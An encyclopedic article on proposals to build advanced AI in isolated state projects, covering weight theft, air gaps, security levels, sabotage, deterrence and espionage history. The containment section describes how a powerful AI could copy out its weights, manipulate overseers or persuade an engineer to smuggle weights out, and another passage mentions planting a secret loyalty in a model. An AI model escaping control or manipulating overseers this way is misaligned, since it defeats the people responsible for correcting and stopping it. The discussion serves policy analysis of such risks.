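# Isolated national AGI projects and the case for keeping advanced AI off international networks

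## What it means to isolate a national AI project

An isolated national AI project is a state-run or state-directed effort to build advanced artificial intelligence while restricting connections to outside networks, access by outsiders, and publication. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Its laboratory at Los Alamos appeared on no map, and its scientists lived on site under monitored communication. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes calls in Washington and Silicon Valley for a comparable programme in AI. Full isolation remains mostly a proposal, but partial isolation already exists in several forms.

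### What a project has to protect

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Unlike a chess program, which beats every human at chess but can do nothing else, an AGI could both close a firm's accounts and plan a chemistry experiment. Some definitions are stricter. According to AI Frontiers, the leading American companies aim to build an AGI that can automate all cognitive tasks, so two governments could disagree about whether the same system counts as AGI.

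The abilities of such a system are stored in its model weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training and then uses to turn a prompt into an answer. Like a digital film, the weights are a file that costs a fortune to produce but that anyone with a copy and the right equipment can use. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, gave reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that class cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. At those 2024 prices, the money spent training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 11 trillion words of output. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, adds that a thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Nobody monitors a copy that runs on the thief's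 own machines, and further training can remove the model's built-in refusals.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how for building a model. Examples in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) include the transformer, the network design beneath modern language models, and tuning a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who learns an insight can use it in every later model without taking anything else from the developer. Experts at the group's workshop thought that an idea as consequential as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance roughly every eight months. But a stolen insight is useless without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, whereas stolen weights can be run almost at once.

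Some of a model's abilities can also leak without anyone copying its weights. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to reproduce some of its abilities. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used distillation from OpenAI's o1 model to build its own R1. Nobody needs to distill an open-weight model to get its abilities, because anyone can download the weights. RAND leaves published models out of its security scheme, since guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing.

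### Air gaps, data diodes and SCIFs

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside. For example, a laptop is air-gapped if its wireless card has been removed and its owner transfers files to it only by memory stick. Data can still cross the gap through controlled manual transfers, but a careless transfer removes the protection. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

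A data diode is hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. A sealed facility can use one to receive text and software without letting the model's weights leave over the same connection. It can use another to send alarms and logs to a monitoring team outside without giving intruders a way in through that connection.

A Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, or SCIF, is a US government room or building for handling highly classified information. AI Frontiers describes SCIFs with thick concrete walls, armed guards, air-gapped computers and zones where even fitness trackers are forbidden. It predicts that a state AI project would need more than most SCIFs offer, including its own disconnected servers and an investigation of where every component came from.

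### Four barriers

A state can isolate a project by restricting its networks, its people, its knowledge or movement across its border, and each restriction prevents a different kind of loss.

The network barrier applies to machines. Its strictest form is an air gap. A milder form is to limit the rate at which data enters and leaves, which some high-security data centres can do, according to Guo and Tomlinson (2026) in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST. A network barrier makes remote intrusion harder, but it doesn't stop an employee from explaining the training method to an outsider in person.

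At the strictest level that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, staff hold clearances, never work on the protected insights from home, accept travel restrictions and may live in supervised housing on site. The number of people with access matters as much as how well they are vetted. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo imagined a company that gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98 per cent confident in each of them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them leaks is about 64 per cent (1 − 0.98^50). The 98 per cent is an illustration, not a measurement, but the calculation shows why some of RAND's experts wanted access cut to the low tens of people. Others in the same study thought so deep a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

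The outer barrier around a project's knowledge is secrecy. Staff publish no papers and give no conference talks, and the project reviews what they post online. The inner barrier is compartmentalisation, under which each researcher learns only the part of the work that he or she needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues organise their whole scheme around compartmentalisation, and at the scheme's top level nobody belongs to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. They acknowledge that this hinders AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas.

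The border barrier restricts people and hardware by country. A government may require domestically made chips or admit only its own nationals. A security clearance depends instead on a person's record, so a foreigner can pass. Excluding foreigners could seriously hurt a project in the United States. AI Frontiers reports that, by one count, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, and it doubts that a project could complete background checks on a large share of the people it would want to hire. Requiring domestic chips removes one dependence on foreign factories, but the computers that use those chips can still be connected to the open internet.

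A project can easily have some of these barriers without the others. "Sovereign AI" is AI whose infrastructure, data or models a state controls itself, and a ministry can run such a system on domestic servers while offering it to every citizen through a public website. That system has a border barrier but no network barrier. Conversely, an agency can install a finished commercial model on a classified network. The agency's copy has no outside connection, although the company that built it may sell the same model to the public, hire from abroad and publish some of its methods. A developer that stops publishing but lets its engineers work on connected laptops has raised only the barrier around knowledge. Readers therefore learn little from hearing that a programme is "isolated" unless they know which barriers are meant.

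### Training a model and using a finished one

Isolating the training of a new model is different from isolating the use of a finished one, such as the classified copy of a commercial model. RAND treats training and use as separate environments with separate needs, and lists "on-premises deployment", in which another organisation runs the model independently, as its own case.

Isolated use is the easier of the two. The weights of a large model take up terabytes, so staff can carry them into a closed building once, on a stack of drives, and run them there. If the model is open-weight, they need no agreement with the developer beyond the licence. In *Securing Intelligence*, a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) recommend air-gapped AI for national defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. They worry mostly about what users type, because a cloud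 provider sees its clients' queries, and they cite the leak of Samsung's proprietary source code through ChatGPT. Isolated use protects an agency's secrets from the provider, and can do so even if anyone may download the model.

Training is much more demanding. Guo and Tomlinson describe networks that must scale to tens of thousands of accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI calculations. These chips constantly exchange gradients, the corrections by which the model learns, so they have to work as one machine. In the largest centres, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed node can halt a run that lasts weeks. A sealed site therefore needs spare parts and trusted staff to fit them.

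An isolated project still needs data and software from outside. Training uses text, images, video and other raw material, which engineers first clean and convert. It also depends on many drivers and software libraries, much of this code written elsewhere and often revised. A fixed dataset can be physically carried across an air gap, even if it is large. RAND repeats a rumour that GPT-4's came to more than ten terabytes, which would fit easily in a van. A continuing supply is harder to provide, and Guo and Tomlinson note that training and AI services often draw on outside sources in real time. Each delivery also gives an attacker an opening. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts rated attacks through the software supply chain as feasible even for weak adversaries.

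Guo and Tomlinson point out that producing answers from a language model makes even heavier demands on memory than training does, and a service with millions of users also needs large data centres. But an agency with a few thousand analysts can choose a small installation, which a team training a frontier model cannot do.

Training and public service also differ in the direction data must travel. Nothing has to leave a training site until the model is finished, so the site can use a data diode that only lets data in. A model that serves the public must send out answers, which others can use to train their own models through distillation. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights. A state could therefore train a model in complete isolation and still lose much of the benefit soon after opening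 it to customers.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades protection by the attacker it can probably defeat. The headcounts and budgets below are its rough upper bounds for a single operation:

- SL1 stops amateurs, such as one person with a few days and $1,000.
- SL2 stops most opportunistic professionals, such as one capable hacker with several weeks and $10,000.
- SL3 stops criminal syndicates of ten professionals with several months and $1 million, and also disloyal insiders, who have less money but better access.
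- SL4 stops most standard operations by leading state services, with 100 specialists, a year and $10 million.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, with 1,000 specialists, several years and $1 billion.

RAND's scale requires complete network isolation for stored weights only at SL5, and even there it makes an exception for models in production use. SL5 also requires, among other things, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret material and eight independent layers of security, so a disconnected building with lax guards would fall well short of it. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 unattainable with existing means. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a later attempt to turn it into requirements for a data centre. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guesses that most leading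 developers are between SL2 and SL3.

The 2024 scale covers only weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have added a parallel scale for insights, and a project may be at level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. How much of an organisation must be isolated depends on which scale its planners use. Nevo told AI Frontiers that SL5 would not put a whole laboratory inside a SCIF, because most staff never need to read the full weights directly. Insights are in people's heads, documents and conversations, and the top insight level restricts all work on protected insights to approved secure sites. Protecting insights could therefore isolate most of the researchers, rather than the small group that may be enough for weights.

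### Whether such a project exists

As of early October 2026, no government appears to have publicly confirmed a fully isolated project to build AGI. Official names can mislead. President Donald Trump has announced a US "Super Intelligence Force", but Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп оголосив про створення у США Сил суперінтелекту* describes a body that coordinates federal dealings with companies, infrastructure operators and civic groups, and does not mention a laboratory. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, explains that the president now uses that term for artificial intelligence in general.

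The lack of confirmation is weak evidence that no such project exists, because a state running one would have good reason to deny it or keep silent. Tens of thousands of accelerators and the electricity to run them are hard to hide, but a government could do secret work inside a publicly known data centre.

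## Arguments for and against a closed state project

The best-known case for a closed state project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, an essay of June 2024, he predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Others have since made similar proposals. They share an argument that runs roughly as follows:

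1. Advanced AI will decide which states hold military and economic power.
2. Rival states will therefore try to steal it or sabotage it.
3. Private companies cannot stop a determined state from doing so.
4. So the government must take over the work and close it off.

The conclusion is that the state should both take over AGI development and close it off, but neither step requires the other. A state project can be open, as NASA's Apollo programme was, and a private project can be well guarded. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests that the government could supply strong security to several companies or require it of them. Someone who accepts all three premises still has to show that these milder remedies would fail.

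### Three versions of the case

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, to make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and he thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. He argues that the risk of theft almost justifies a government project by itself, because no company could withstand Chinese intelligence once stealing model weights became its first priority. He also argues that Americans would not let a chief executive command the nuclear arsenal, so they should not let one command superintelligence. Finally, he expects competing companies to struggle to slow down together when a model begins to look unsafe, whereas a single project with a comfortable lead could give up part of it to work on safety.

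His project would resemble a defence contract more than a nationalised industry. Cloud providers, AI developers and the government would form a joint venture, Congress would fund it, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Britain, Japan and South Korea might join.

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive. He argues from historical examples that the government will step in, whether or not it should. In late February 2020 New York's mayor was still playing down Covid, and within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10 per cent of GDP. Work on the atomic bomb also started slowly. The physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research after Albert Einstein's letter to the president in 1939, and the full-scale effort began in December 1941. These cases show that Washington can act suddenly after long neglect, but not that it will do so for AI. Aschenbrenner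 expects it to step in between late 2026 and 2028, a period that has only just begun.

Other precedents weigh against a closed state project. Armies depend on electricity, steel and jet engines, yet governments mostly buy these from private industry and keep secret only the last steps that turn them into weapons. Whether AGI is more like electricity or the atomic bomb depends on how much work separates a trained model from a military capability. The state has reason to guard a model that can plan and carry out a crippling cyberattack on request. But if the attack also needs classified data and specialised equipment, the state can guard those and leave the model to industry.

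In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gave the idea official backing. Its top recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The wording concerns speed and money, and only the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests secrecy. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) define such a project as a government initiative that pools private resources and spends on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes, but they do not specify how secret it would be.

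Gladstone AI, an American firm that works on AI and national security, centred its version on security. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) drew on a year of work and more than 100 interviews with intelligence officers, special forces operators, AI researchers and others. They call for a new data centre with security built in from the start, and they want the project to support an offensive campaign to disrupt similar projects abroad. They leave open whether the state should nationalise the companies or hire them.

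Their boldest factual claim is that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI company. They cite several public cases of Chinese hacking and theft, but much of their evidence comes from unnamed insiders. One researcher told them of a running joke that his employer was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything there. The joke is good evidence of how staff regarded their security, but it reveals little about what anyone stole. The published version also has long redactions, so outsiders cannot check parts of the case.

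### Preventing theft

Harris and Harris describe how theft could turn an American lead into a Chinese one. In their scenario, Chinese intelligence notices that an American company is close to superintelligence and copies what it needs, then quietly sabotages the company's further work and passes the stolen material to Chinese developers to finish. American agencies do not spy on American companies, so at any given time the Chinese government may know more about OpenAI's latest model than the US government does.

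To prevent this, Aschenbrenner would impose extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside a SCIF, reduced freedom to leave and state protection for the data centres. Most of these measures restrict people, and nationality is a poor guide to who needs monitoring. Harris and Harris say that China uses family and financial ties to recruit sources, including US citizens.

It is unclear whether model weights would be harder to steal from one state project than from several companies. Forethought notes that a merged project would give attackers fewer security systems to breach and have better access to government help. But some weaknesses grow with the number of staff and buildings, so a large enough project could be more vulnerable than the companies it replaced. A single project would also attract heavier attacks, and perhaps earlier ones, before its defences were ready. Forethought guesses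 that a merger would do more to protect weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has both the means and the strongest motive to steal them.

### Preventing sabotage

A saboteur can make the project fail without taking anything out of it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists several methods. A bribed or blackmailed insider can alter the training data or the weights. Hackers can degrade a training run so slightly that the finished model only performs worse than its builders expected. Attackers can also disable the cooling system or a nearby power station, and as a last resort a state can fire missiles at the data center. The subtler methods are hard to notice because training runs are unpredictable even without interference.

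An air gap prevents remote access to the training machines, but it doesn't protect against insiders, missiles or attacks on a power station outside the site. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres, and disconnecting those buildings from the internet would not have protected them. The strikes show that a state at odds with the United States will attack data centres and that its drones can reach them. They are weak evidence about how states would treat a secret AI project, because Amazon's data centres are commercial sites.

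Isolation could make a physical strike on the project more damaging. A cloud company with many connected sites can shift customers' work from a damaged building to an intact one, while a sealed project that trains its model at a single site cannot move the training elsewhere. It could store a spare copy of the weights at another location, but that would give thieves another place to steal them from.

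Burying the machines would protect them better against missiles, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and push total spending to several hundred billion dollars. It would also be hard to cool or enlarge, and saboteurs would have years to interfere with its construction. A government that is serious about preventing sabotage therefore needs air defences, a protected electricity supply and more than one site, as well as an air gap.

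### Hiding the size of a lead

A leading state may want to hide the size of its lead so that rivals neither speed up nor attack it. The project would have to keep its best models off the market, stop its researchers from publishing and conceal its test results. Hiding the project's existence would be much harder. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that satellites would easily spot a compound in the American desert, and competitors would notice if hundreds of well-known researchers stopped publishing at once.

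Concealing a project's progress helps only if rivals underestimate it, and rivals who know that the project exists may overestimate it instead. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recalls that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their haste on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine a worse error, in which one state hides its work and another fires missiles at a data centre it wrongly believes is training the most advanced model.

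Secrecy also hides the project from the government's own overseers. Aschenbrenner notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. He would not repeat this, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He would make the project's existence public while keeping its methods and model weights secret.

### Containing the AI

Isolation can also protect the outside world from the model. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a powerful enough system could copy its weights to outside machines or manipulate the people overseeing it, possibly before training ends. An air gap blocks direct copying, but a persuasive model could still talk an engineer into taking the weights out on a drive, so containment also requires limits on what the model may do and who may talk to it. In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, the official who carries out orders to halt training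 would have no contact with the model while on duty.

An air gap is also a drawback in an emergency, because nobody can switch the machines off remotely. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the president send the order through that same official on site. A one-way line into the building could carry a shutdown signal, but then the site would no longer be strictly air-gapped, and a saboteur might forge the signal.

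The harder problem is that the people running a project will want to use what they build. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed, and think people would probably lose control if they let the copies design their own successors without restraint. A sealed building would keep the copies off the internet, but the staff would still study their findings and act on them. Harris and Harris also want the project to produce AI-powered capabilities to use against adversaries, and a system with no connection to the outside world cannot act against them directly. Containment is easiest to justify during training and testing, before anyone has decided that a model is safe to use.

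### Avoiding dependence on foreign suppliers

American data centres rely on Chinese factories for key components, and Harris and Harris warn that China could modify many of them for spying or sabotage. Taiwan makes and packages most of the AI chips. To escape this dependence, a state needs its own factories, a trusted stockpile or very thorough inspections.

An air gap only partly protects against bugged components. It stops them from sending data over outside networks, but they might still leak information by radio, and they can be set to fail on a chosen date. Domestic supply addresses these remaining dangers, and a state could pursue it openly through public contracts and subsidies.

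Harris and Harris write that the United States may have to start building a secure data centre within months, but they expect moving the supply chains home to take years. They accept that an early project would have to use some suspect parts, and say the available precautions involve hard trade-offs.

### Whether rivals would let the project finish

Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a US superintelligence project because they expect other states to stop it. If the United States sent its top researchers and most of its chips to a desert compound with the stated aim of building superintelligence, China would have reason to disable the project before it finished, whichever outcome it expected. Success would let Washington dictate terms to Beijing, and losing control of the system would endanger everyone, including China.

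*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff in which states are deterred from seeking dominance through AI because rivals would sabotage their projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already exists because AI projects are easy to sabotage. Rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage. If those failed, they could turn to open cyberattacks, then to missiles, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. To keep the standoff stable, states would build data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them and allow inspections. AI systems might one day carry out those inspections and report only whether a site complied, so that no foreign inspector would see its secrets.

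Network isolation makes this kind of deterrence more dangerous because a rival who cannot read a project's messages or corrupt its training has fewer mild options. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone. They add that severe and precisely aimed cyberattacks have been rare even in wars between capable states, so the mild options may be weaker than Hendrycks and colleagues assume.

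They also doubt that deterrence can last. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers make progress without giant data centres, which leaves less for rivals to attack. Deterrence also requires every government to believe that the others would strike, and a government that failed to understand the threat could start a war. Even so, they think deterrence deserves further study, since an unrestrained race also raises the risk of nuclear conflict.

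Supporters of a closed project can treat the threat of sabotage as another reason for strong defences. They cannot easily dismiss it, because it follows from their own premise that AGI will decide who holds power. China has as much reason to believe this as the United States does, which gives it a motive for sabotage. One way to weaken that motive is to share the gains. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes that even countries outside the project should benefit from it, so that they have less reason to steal model weights or race.

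### Whether a lead would last

Advocates of a closed project hope it will give the state a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority great enough to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first state to build AGI would gain one. If AI advanced through numbered levels, a state at level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. The leader therefore needs a wide gap, and followers can close a gap cheaply by distilling the leader's models or stealing its weights. They think it very unlikely that any quick fix could bring companies up to security levels SL4 or SL5 within a few months.

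Aschenbrenner starts from the same poor security and concludes that the state must take over. The disagreement is about whether closing off a project can work in time. Harris and Harris say that builders cannot add security to a finished data centre and that essential infrastructure takes years to deliver. If they are right, a project launched in a panic would begin with methods, and perhaps weights, that rivals had already stolen. Those rivals would not catch up at once, because they would also need enough chips and the skill to improve what they stole.

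If AI systems began rapidly designing better ones, one state could gain a wide lead before others caught up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make that state more likely to lose control of its systems, in which case no state would have the advantage.

They summarise their case in a table of payoffs. In the view they oppose, two states that both hold back get 3 points each, and two that both race get 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so racing scores higher whatever the rival does. To reflect the dangers of a race and doubts about the lead, they cut mutual racing to 1 and lone racing to 3, and conclude that racing no longer dominates. With those numbers, however, a state still does as well by racing as by holding back if its rival holds back (3 in both cases), and better by racing if its rival races (1 instead of 0). Their conclusion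 therefore depends on the further claim that racing makes a rival likelier to race. They also deny that a race to AGI had begun when they wrote in 2025, whereas Harris and Harris say that it had.

### An open programme on the Apollo model

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, want a large national programme without the secrecy. Matt Chessen is a former US diplomat, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They reject the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" because, unlike the atomic bomb, which had one use, it will have thousands. They expect the country that applies it most widely to benefit most. Their programme would spread AI through schools, small businesses and health care. It would also pay for safety research, new energy supplies and approaches that private investors neglect.

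They think secrecy would undermine all of this, because people avoid technologies they distrust. Their example is nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but still lost public support, partly because of its association with the bomb. They also fear that a militarised project would provoke a contest to build data centres and power stations. China excels at such construction, and planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035.

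This plan is closer to Aschenbrenner's than the titles suggest. He too expects private companies to sell civilian versions of the technology once the most dangerous period has passed, much as Boeing built bombers before the 707 airliner. Chessen and Martell call the most expensive models critical national assets that need protection from theft and manipulation, so an Apollo-style programme would still need something like a closed vault for its best weights. They reject closing off everything else, and they think the basic knowledge has already spread too far to recall.

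### Concentrated power and lost scrutiny

Forethought thinks merging Western AGI projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it calls this view very uncertain. Competing companies have reason to sell their best models and examine their rivals' products. With only one project, fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, and someone inside could more easily give the AI a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. In the worst case, a small group could use the system to seize permanent control of the country.

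Aschenbrenner thinks private companies are the greater danger. He argues that a chief executive who alone controlled superintelligence could overthrow the government, and notes that special governance arrangements at AI companies failed at their first test. He writes that the US military could already seize power, but that courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have prevented it from doing so for centuries.

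But those restraints work partly because a coup needs the cooperation of many people, and a coup backed by an army of obedient AI systems would need far fewer. Forethought suggests some checks for a single project, such as a ban on political lobbying and a rule that many companies may adapt and sell its models, but asks what would make the project respect such rules once it held enormous power. A state monopoly can also abandon openness more easily than a company, which can lose customers to a competitor if it does so.

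Secrecy makes the problem worse by removing outside critics from a project that already has no outside competitors. It is a separate choice from having a single project, because several rival projects could all be closed and a single one could publish its risk assessments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that legislators and the public need time and information to adapt to AGI, and that a secret race gives them little of either.

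### Safeguards inside a closed project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development. She asks what would make such a project less dangerous and proposes seven safeguards:

- Technical staff would report dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power and whenever a listed ability appeared. Protected channels would carry urgent warnings and dissent.
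- Anyone on the technical staff could halt a training run at once. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.
- A civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve each new stage of training or internal use. The riskiest steps would need a supermajority.
- Auditors would examine how the project managed its risks, while a separate team estimated the probability of catastrophe.
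- An intelligence and planning office, independent of the builders, would track foreign progress and prepare for crises.
- A research group outside the secure core would develop ways to verify international agreements on AI.
- A board-approved plan would limit how much authority AI researchers received and how far they could speed up the work.

She gives precedents for several of these. The US government has a priority system for urgent intelligence called CRITIC, which in its first year cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. At Toyota, any worker on the production line can stop it by pulling a cord. She borrows her process for dissenters from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where an independent panel reviews technical objections, and adds a surrogate to speak for anyone who wants to remain anonymous.

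Two of the planning office's scenarios concern the failure of isolation. If a foreign state stole the weights, nobody could recall them, so the project would need to plan in advance for crisis diplomacy with that state. If a group inside the project tried to seize power, the government might need an emergency shutdown or military force.

All seven safeguards operate within the project or elsewhere in the government, so they replace only part of the scrutiny that competitors and journalists provide. American law may not protect people who use them. Contractors can legally report a "substantial and specific danger", but that is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risks. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to accept a reasonable belief instead of proof.

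The safeguards would also slow the project down. Before each stage, the builders would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to proceed. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models far beyond those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are probably necessary. A government that adopted her rules to win a race would soon have to choose between following the rules and trying to win.

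### How much computing power a state could add

Supporters of a national project expect it to be faster and safer from spies. In July 2025 Berg and Ho, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that a US project could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. That is roughly 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4 and 500 times that used for the largest model when they made the estimate.

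One of their calculations starts with money. At its peak, NASA's budget during the Apollo programme took about 0.8 per cent of US GDP, equivalent to $244 billion a year in 2025. Berg and Ho assume three years at that rate, with 80 per cent of the money going to hardware and chips that deliver 30 per cent more computation per dollar each year. The chips run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 per cent of capacity, and a less precise number format doubles their speed:

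0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 operations

Berg and Ho also projected Nvidia's sales in the United States and considered a single project that used nearly all the chips. It would have computing power equivalent to 27 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips and could perform about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. The machines would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think that gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply this power if the government gave the project priority.

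An earlier Epoch study projected runs of this size for around 2030, so the project would gain about two years. Pooling existing chips alone would gain about one year. Both estimates assume plentiful money and firm political support, and do not account for the rise in chip prices that such demand would cause. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. Engineers also need time for trial runs at each new scale, and more money does not always shorten the trials.

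The estimate also leaves out the delays that isolation would cause. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that burying the data centre would add several years to its construction. A delay that long would cancel the gain. Even if the government built above ground, vetting thousands of people and replacing foreign parts would take time.

Private spending has since passed the level that Berg and Ho imagined for the state. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) put the four companies' planned investment for the year at almost three times the Apollo figure, although that total covers more than AI and includes sites abroad. No single site has come close to the project's imagined scale. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, September 2026) listed Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts,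 roughly an eighth of what the national project would need. The state's main contribution would now be to concentrate chips and electricity at one site, which would also give a saboteur a single target.

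## Cases of espionage and intrusion, from the atomic bomb to AI companies

The Soviet Union had sources inside the Manhattan Project while scientists there were designing the bomb. Advocates of a closed AI project often take the Manhattan Project as their model. Later intruders got into military and industrial networks that had no direct connection to the internet. The known cases at AI companies are more modest and mostly involve documents and conversations rather than model weights.

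### Soviet sources in the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, protected it by using remote sites and dividing the work so that most people knew only their own task. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, operators adjusted the dials of uranium-enrichment machines without learning what the machines produced. Los Alamos had fences, guards and censored mail, but its director, Robert Oppenheimer, wanted physicists to discuss problems across divisions and held a weekly colloquium for them despite Groves's misgivings. The limits on sharing information therefore restricted factory workers far more than the scientists who understood the weapon.

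At least three people at Los Alamos passed information to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and a communist, had been giving Soviet intelligence British atomic research since 1941. He came to America with a British team at the end of 1943, and Groves accepted Britain's word that he was reliable. In June 1945, a month before the first test, Fuchs met a courier in Santa Fe and handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, whom Los Alamos had hired at 18, approached Soviet contacts while on leave in New York in October 1944. David Greenglass, an army machinist, supplied rough sketches of moulds for the explosive charges that compressed the bomb's core. All three had permission to be at Los Alamos, and they passed on what they knew during approved time away from the site.

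American codebreakers in the Venona programme eventually exposed them by decrypting wartime Soviet telegrams. Investigators identified Fuchs in 1949, eight years after he began spying, and he confessed in January 1950. His courier then led the FBI to Greenglass. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951 but never charged him, because its main evidence came from decrypts that the government did not want to reveal in court. The public learned of his role only in the mid-1990s.

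The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium design, on 29 August 1949. The CIA had thought the most likely date was mid-1953. Estimates of the time espionage saved usually range from one to two years. In 1951, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated 18 months or more. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judges that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb without espionage by 1951 or 1952, roughly two years later than they did.

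These estimates are uncertain because finding uranium and making plutonium held the Soviet programme back more than the lack of a design did. Its first production reactor started only in June 1948. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the programme, showed the stolen papers to very few scientists and used them largely to check the others' results. It helped that he could compare Fuchs's account with Hall's. The United States also published some of the knowledge itself. The Smyth Report of August 1945, the official history of its own bomb project, identified which ways of making bomb material had worked.

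A similar saving of time could matter more in AI, where Aschenbrenner expects a lead of a few months to decide a war. A thief that already had enough chips and engineers would not first have to build the equivalent of a plutonium reactor.

### Agent.btz and Stuxnet

The US military keeps its classified networks apart from the public internet, but in 2008 a malicious program called Agent.btz got into them. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, gave the official account in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010. Someone inserted an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and the program copied itself onto a network run by US Central Command. It then spread through unclassified and classified systems. Staff routinely used removable drives to move files between machines, so the program could travel on those drives.

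According to a *Washington Post* investigation by Ellen Nakashima (2011), analysts at the National Security Agency found the infection in October 2008, when they noticed the program trying to contact its controllers from inside a classified network. F-Secure, a Finnish antivirus company, had found the program some months earlier. The military banned removable drives for more than a year and took about 14 months to clean its machines.

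Lynn blamed an unnamed foreign intelligence agency and called the episode the most significant breach of US military computers ever. He did not say what, if anything, the intruders obtained. The program could enter a classified network on a drive, but it could get data out only over an internet connection or on another drive. *Wired* reported in 2010 that some people who had worked on the clean-up doubted, partly for that reason, that it was an espionage operation.

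Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, that targeted the uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The computers that controlled the plant's centrifuges were not connected to the internet, but the worm could spread on removable drives and did not have to send anything back. The security company Symantec traced the known infections of 2009 and 2010 to five organisations in Iran. Later research identified them as suppliers of industrial equipment, whose engineers could have unknowingly carried the worm into the plant. Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported in 2019 that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had helped deliver an early version.

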